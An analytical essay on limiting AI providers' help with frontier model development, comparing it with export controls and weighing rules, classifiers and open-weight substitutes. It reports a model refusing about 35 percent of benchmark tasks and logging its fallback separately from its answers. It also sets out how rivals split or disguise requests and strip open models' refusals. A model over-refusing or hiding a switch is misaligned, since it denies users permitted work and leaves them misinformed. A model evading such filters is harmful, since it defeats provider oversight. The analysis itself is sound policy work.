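| Block on Claude Fable 5 | Help with frontier model development | List of tasks | Requests, answers and files, but not the project | Some ordinary machine learning | Requests that a rival disguises or splits up | Fallback model, public code, open-weight models | Anthropic made the limit visible |
| Model refusals of safety research | Help that the model judges harmful | The model's own judgment | The stated purpose | Training a model to be less self-preserving | Requests with a false safety purpose | Other developers' models | Newer models refuse less |
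| Contract terms | Use of a model to build competitors | Competition with the provider | Account details and patterns of use | A student's small classifier, on a literal reading | Purchases through resellers | Less protected models, resold transcripts | Account bans and identity checks |
| Machine tools | Machines that can make weapon parts | Number of axes and positioning precision | The machine and its papers | Sales of machines that China could already make | Machines with false descriptions or destinations | Other member countries, later China and Taiwan | Members changed the measure of precision |
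| Production know-how | Unpublished technical knowledge | Whether a controlled product requires it, and who receives it | Contracts, employers and publications | Some teaching on laboratory equipment | Lessons that leave out one kind of "use" | Published research, foreign engineers | Exemption for fundamental research |
| Intrusion software | Tools for making and running hacking programs | What the program does, later also who uses it and why | What sellers know about customers | Reports of software flaws | Spyware sales that a government approves | Underground sellers | Exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks |
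| Chips, weights and model access | AI chips, model weights, use of two models | Performance, training compute, nationality | Chips at a port, but little about copied weights or remote users | All use of Fable 5 while Anthropic could not check nationality | Redesigned, smuggled or remotely rented chips | Chinese chips, open-weight models | New chip formula; officials withdrew the other two rules |
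| Limits on developers, and the draft treaty | Capabilities research, or the resulting model | Purpose, waiting time, perplexity or compute | Staff projects and large clusters | Safety work that also makes models more useful | Gains from reinforcement learning, hidden research | Developers and countries outside the limit | None so far |

Rule-makers mostly improved their measurements when restricting physical goods. Wassenaar's members kept counting the axes of machine tools but replaced positioning accuracy with repeatability, and the Commerce Department rewrote its chip formula. For software and know-how, rule-makers mostly kept their definitions and exempted legitimate work. Help with AI research is closer to know-how, so well-chosen exemptions would probably improve a restriction more than a longer or more exact list of tasks.

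The cases also differ in what enforcers learn after a violation. Machines and chips may eventually be found, which is how officials discovered some of the worst violations. But an AI provider may never learn that one of its answers helped train a rival's model.

### Seven requests under five rules

Suppose a provider could choose any one of five simple rules for help with AI development:

- The task list restricts distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design and kernels for non-standard chips, much as Anthropic's autumn list does.
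- The threshold restricts help with any job on more than 1,000 processors.
- The purpose rule restricts work meant to advance frontier models or enable misuse.
- The person rule allows help only for members of vetted universities, public laboratories and nonprofits.
- The product rule restricts help with any capable model whose safeguards will be weaker than those of the provider's own model.

The next table applies these rules to seven requests, on the generous assumption that the provider knows everything in the left-hand column.

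| Request | Task list | Threshold | Purpose | Person | Product | Fact that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist fixes a data loader for a small model | Allow | Allow | Allow | Restrict | Allow | Is the small model a trial for a large one? |
| A university debugs training on 64 processors | Restrict | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Is this the full run or a rehearsal? |
| An AI company runs the same code on 10,000 processors | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Unclear | What safeguards will the finished model have? |
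| A national weather service writes a kernel for an unusual chip, for climate modelling | Probably restrict | Unclear | Allow | Allow | Allow | Would the kernel also speed up language models? |
| A rival developer's safety team makes a helpful-only model for tests | Allow | Allow | Allow | Restrict | Restrict | Who will be able to use it? |
| An independent researcher does interpretability work on an open-weight model | Allow | Allow | Allow | Restrict | Unclear | Will the researcher publish altered weights? |
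| A retailer reduces its chatbot's needless refusals | Allow | Allow | Allow | Restrict | Unclear | Will it still refuse dangerous requests? |

None of the seven requests gets the same result under all five rules. The purpose rule allows six of them, but only because the table is based on the senders' stated purposes. The person rule restricts five, including the hobbyist's request about a data loader, the part of a program that feeds training text to the model. That request is almost certainly harmless unless the hobbyist is really a developer testing settings for a much larger run.

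The university and the company send the same code, so the task list gives both the same result. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that harmless machine-learning work can trigger its classifier, and a request like the university's is an obvious candidate. The threshold separates the two senders correctly only if the provider learns how many processors each uses, which neither has to disclose. If the company's finished model will have better safeguards than the provider's own, the product rule allows the help despite the request's size, but the other four rules still restrict it.

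The weather service's request is the only one that an expert could probably settle by reading the code. A kernel that multiplies large matrices would be useful for language models as well as climate work, while one that calculates how air moves between neighbouring points on a map would be of little use for language models. The threshold might or might not cover the request, because large climate models can also run on thousands of processors.

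For the helpful-only model, the purpose rule and the product rule conflict directly. The risk depends mainly on whether the developer keeps the model private. The threshold doesn't help, because this kind of training can take very little compute. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can carry out post-training by themselves, gives each agent ten hours on a single H100 processor.

The interpretability researcher can't easily avoid the problem by studying a closed model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that some of this research needs direct access to a model's parameters, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for it. The researcher therefore needs an open-weight model to study and, probably, an AI assistant to help write the experiments. The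 experiments may include switching off the model's refusals, which does little harm unless the researcher releases the modified model.

The retailer could settle its case by running a standard set of dangerous requests through the chatbot before and after the change. The provider can't do this when the retailer's request arrives, because the changed chatbot doesn't exist yet.

For the company, the safety team, the researcher and the retailer alike, the missing fact is what they will do after they get the help. No classifier can find that fact in the request. The provider would have to ask for a commitment, such as a promise to keep the helpful-only model private, and check later whether the user kept it.

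A provider could also combine rules, using the task list to flag requests and an approved project description to clear them. The university and the weather service would then get help, and the company would not. But a user could still get help removing the refusals from an open model, because that task isn't on the list.

### Why the same failures recur

Lists tend to grow because officials may later be blamed for leaving out a dangerous item, while hardly anyone notices a harmless one that stays on. Lists also go out of date because the experts who could revise them have other work. The Pentagon's list of critical technologies had both problems. It passed 700 pages within a few years, and officials later did not revise nine of its sections for a decade.

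Thresholds have a different weakness. Designers can see from a published number what they need to change, and they will change whatever matters least to their customers. Nvidia's A800, for example, kept the A100's processing speed but exchanges data more slowly. A threshold on AI help would be even easier to get under, since a user would only have to leave the number of processors out of the request.

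Rules about purpose depend on what an applicant plans to do, and an enforcer usually has only the applicant's description of those plans. The Chinese buyers of McDonnell Douglas's machine tools said they would use them for civilian purposes, and American officials could check this only after delivery.

Enforcers who can't verify a purpose often rely on trusted status instead. This fails when a trusted organisation does restricted work, or when someone without the right affiliation does harmless work. It also gives a lot of power to whoever grants the status. In June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a "small set of government-approved partners". A company outside that set had no published standard to meet. Two days earlier, Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported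 that OpenAI was free to release an update to its cybersecurity model while Anthropic's models were under export controls. The OpenAI model scored 85.6 percent at reproducing known software vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

### What a provider can do that an export office cannot

The export-control analogy is too pessimistic in some respects. An export official decides based on an application, whereas an AI provider can examine a whole conversation and change its decision.

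*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses Claude's own assessments to detect misuse. After each answer, the system prompts Claude for a short assessment of the conversation, including the kind of harm involved and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1 percent. Anthropic says the method has found large-scale misuse that its other methods missed.

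These figures cover misuse in general, so the method may do better or worse on AI research. They also measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both systems missed. Still, reviewing whole conversations seems well suited to AI research, because a user who reveals nothing in one request may mention an employer, a cluster or a release date later. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent and very few restricted conversations, the provider should use the flags to choose accounts for human review, not to block people automatically.

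Keeping records can also cause problems for legitimate users. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention requirement would have exposed its private questions. A laboratory with unpublished research could reasonably decline for the same reason. Logging a change also doesn't guarantee that users notice it. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of tasks, and the system recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry instead of in the answer.

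Providers can also correct a rule much faster than governments can. Anthropic replaced its hidden limit on AI research within days, whereas the United States took more than eight years to put its intrusion-software controls into effect. But a correction may not reach all customers at once. Anthropic's 6 August update to its biology classifier applied first to Anthropic's own apps and platform, and customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait. Speed also leaves less time for criticism. Security companies explained the problems with the American intrusion-software rule before it could affect them, but critics learned of Anthropic's limit only after it was in force.

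A provider can also withdraw access and later restore it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in the summer, but withdrawing access can't undo help already given.

### Small requests and the limits of filtering

The analogy overstates how easily an enforcer can recognise what it is supposed to restrict. A user can ask about each part of a pretraining system on a different day, and none of the questions has to look like a request to build a frontier model.

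Exporters have also shipped machine tools in separate parts. Kongsberg described its controllers as spare parts and shipped them separately from Toshiba's mills. But a mill has only a few important parts, and there are shipping papers for each. Someone building a training system, by contrast, might spread hundreds of questions across several companies' models, so no provider would see the whole project.

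Theoretical work gives another reason to be cautious about filters. Providers want a filter to be much cheaper and faster than the model it protects, because it has to check every request. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) explains that such filters can analyse a request only shallowly, while the model may reason about it at length. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no filter much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful requests from innocent ones for some models. They proved a similar result for filters that check answers, which holds even when the filter uses more computing than the model.

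These theorems show that some possible models have no suitable filter, not that any particular classifier fails, and Ball and colleagues grant that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They conclude that developers can't make a model safe through outside filters alone, because judging a request may take as much intelligence as answering it. Anthropic's self-assessment partly addresses this by having the model that answered also judge the conversation. The result about answers still applies, however, because it covers powerful filters too.

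A much simpler limit probably matters more for AI research. When two people send identical code, more computing can't help a filter tell them apart, because the difference isn't in the text. The provider needs other information, such as the rest of the conversation, the account's history or an approved project description.

### How good are the open-weight substitutes?

A rival that can't get help from a leading closed model can run an open-weight one on its own computers, where no provider can monitor or refuse its requests. How much capability it gives up depends on how far open models trail the leading closed ones.

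The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones in general ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Its page *Open-weight models* also lists an October result showing a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Public tests may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot access.

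*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a November test, measured the relevant skills more directly. The researchers asked AI agents to build six parts of the system that produces and runs a language model. Each agent was a model plus a harness, a program that lets the model edit files and run commands. The agents had 4 to 12 hours per task, minimal starting code and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with human-built systems on the same hardware, where a score of 1 means the agent's system matched the human-built one.

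Agents with closed models averaged 1.01, and those with open-weight models averaged 0.53. The best closed agent (using Claude Opus 5.5) scored 1.25, and the best open-weight agent (using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) scored 0.70. Results differed greatly between tasks. The table below shows each raw result divided by the human result, and its last column shows the best open-weight agent, chosen separately for each task.

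| Task (Zhou and colleagues) | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Best open-weight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a small model | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Midtraining | 1.82 | 1.15 | 0.89 |
| Post-training | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Software for running a large model | 1.41 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Harness for a coding agent | 1.07 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Managing a cluster | 1.11 | 0.69 | 1.02 |
| Average | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

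In pretraining and cluster management, an open-weight agent slightly beat the human-built system. The open-weight agents did worst at writing software to run a large model efficiently, where six of the eight produced nothing valid. Without that task, the last column averages 0.95. Choosing the best agent for each task after seeing the results favors the open-weight agents, but a rival with several free models could do something similar by trying them all. The best single open-weight agent cost $4.36 for all six tasks, compared with $425 for Opus 5.5.

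Anthropic used Opus 5 as the fallback when it tested Opus 5.5 with safeguards on. On these tasks, a rival sent to Opus 5 would get only about as much help as it could get from a well-chosen set of open models, so refusing outright instead of falling back would mostly hurt users who don't have their own hardware.

It is also unclear how Opus 5.5 scored so high when Anthropic's classifier for frontier model development covers it. The agent built a pretraining system and a reinforcement-learning system. Opus 5 could have done some of this work as a fallback, since it scored almost as well on pretraining and post-training. The researchers may instead have had an exemption, or the classifier may have treated such small projects as ordinary machine learning. That classification would probably be correct, but a rival could use the same help to prepare a larger project.

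*Singularity-Bench* probably exaggerates what a rival would lose by using open models. The agents had to build most components from scratch, but much of the human-built software they competed with is public. A rival whose open model can't write a good program for running large models can download SGLang, the one that set the human score. But the tests used at most 16 processors, and open models might do much worse on problems that appear only across thousands of processors or on work for which no public software exists. Part of the gap may also come from the harness, the software around the model. GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, scored 0.66 with one harness and 0.37 with the other.

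Open models did much worse at changing a model's weights directly. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 51.0 and Opus 5.5 at 37.6 on such tasks, while the best open-weight agent reached 7.5. That agent used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that scored about the same as the smallest closed models in the test, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest open models. If larger open models are also weak at this, restricting closed models could matter more for work on a model's weights than for ordinary training code.

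Any such advantage is temporary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that hosting sites can remove a model from public view, but its developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Once an open model can do a task well enough, refusing to help with it does little to hold back a capable rival. The provider would have to keep moving the restriction to tasks that only the newest closed models can do, where it has the least experience telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.
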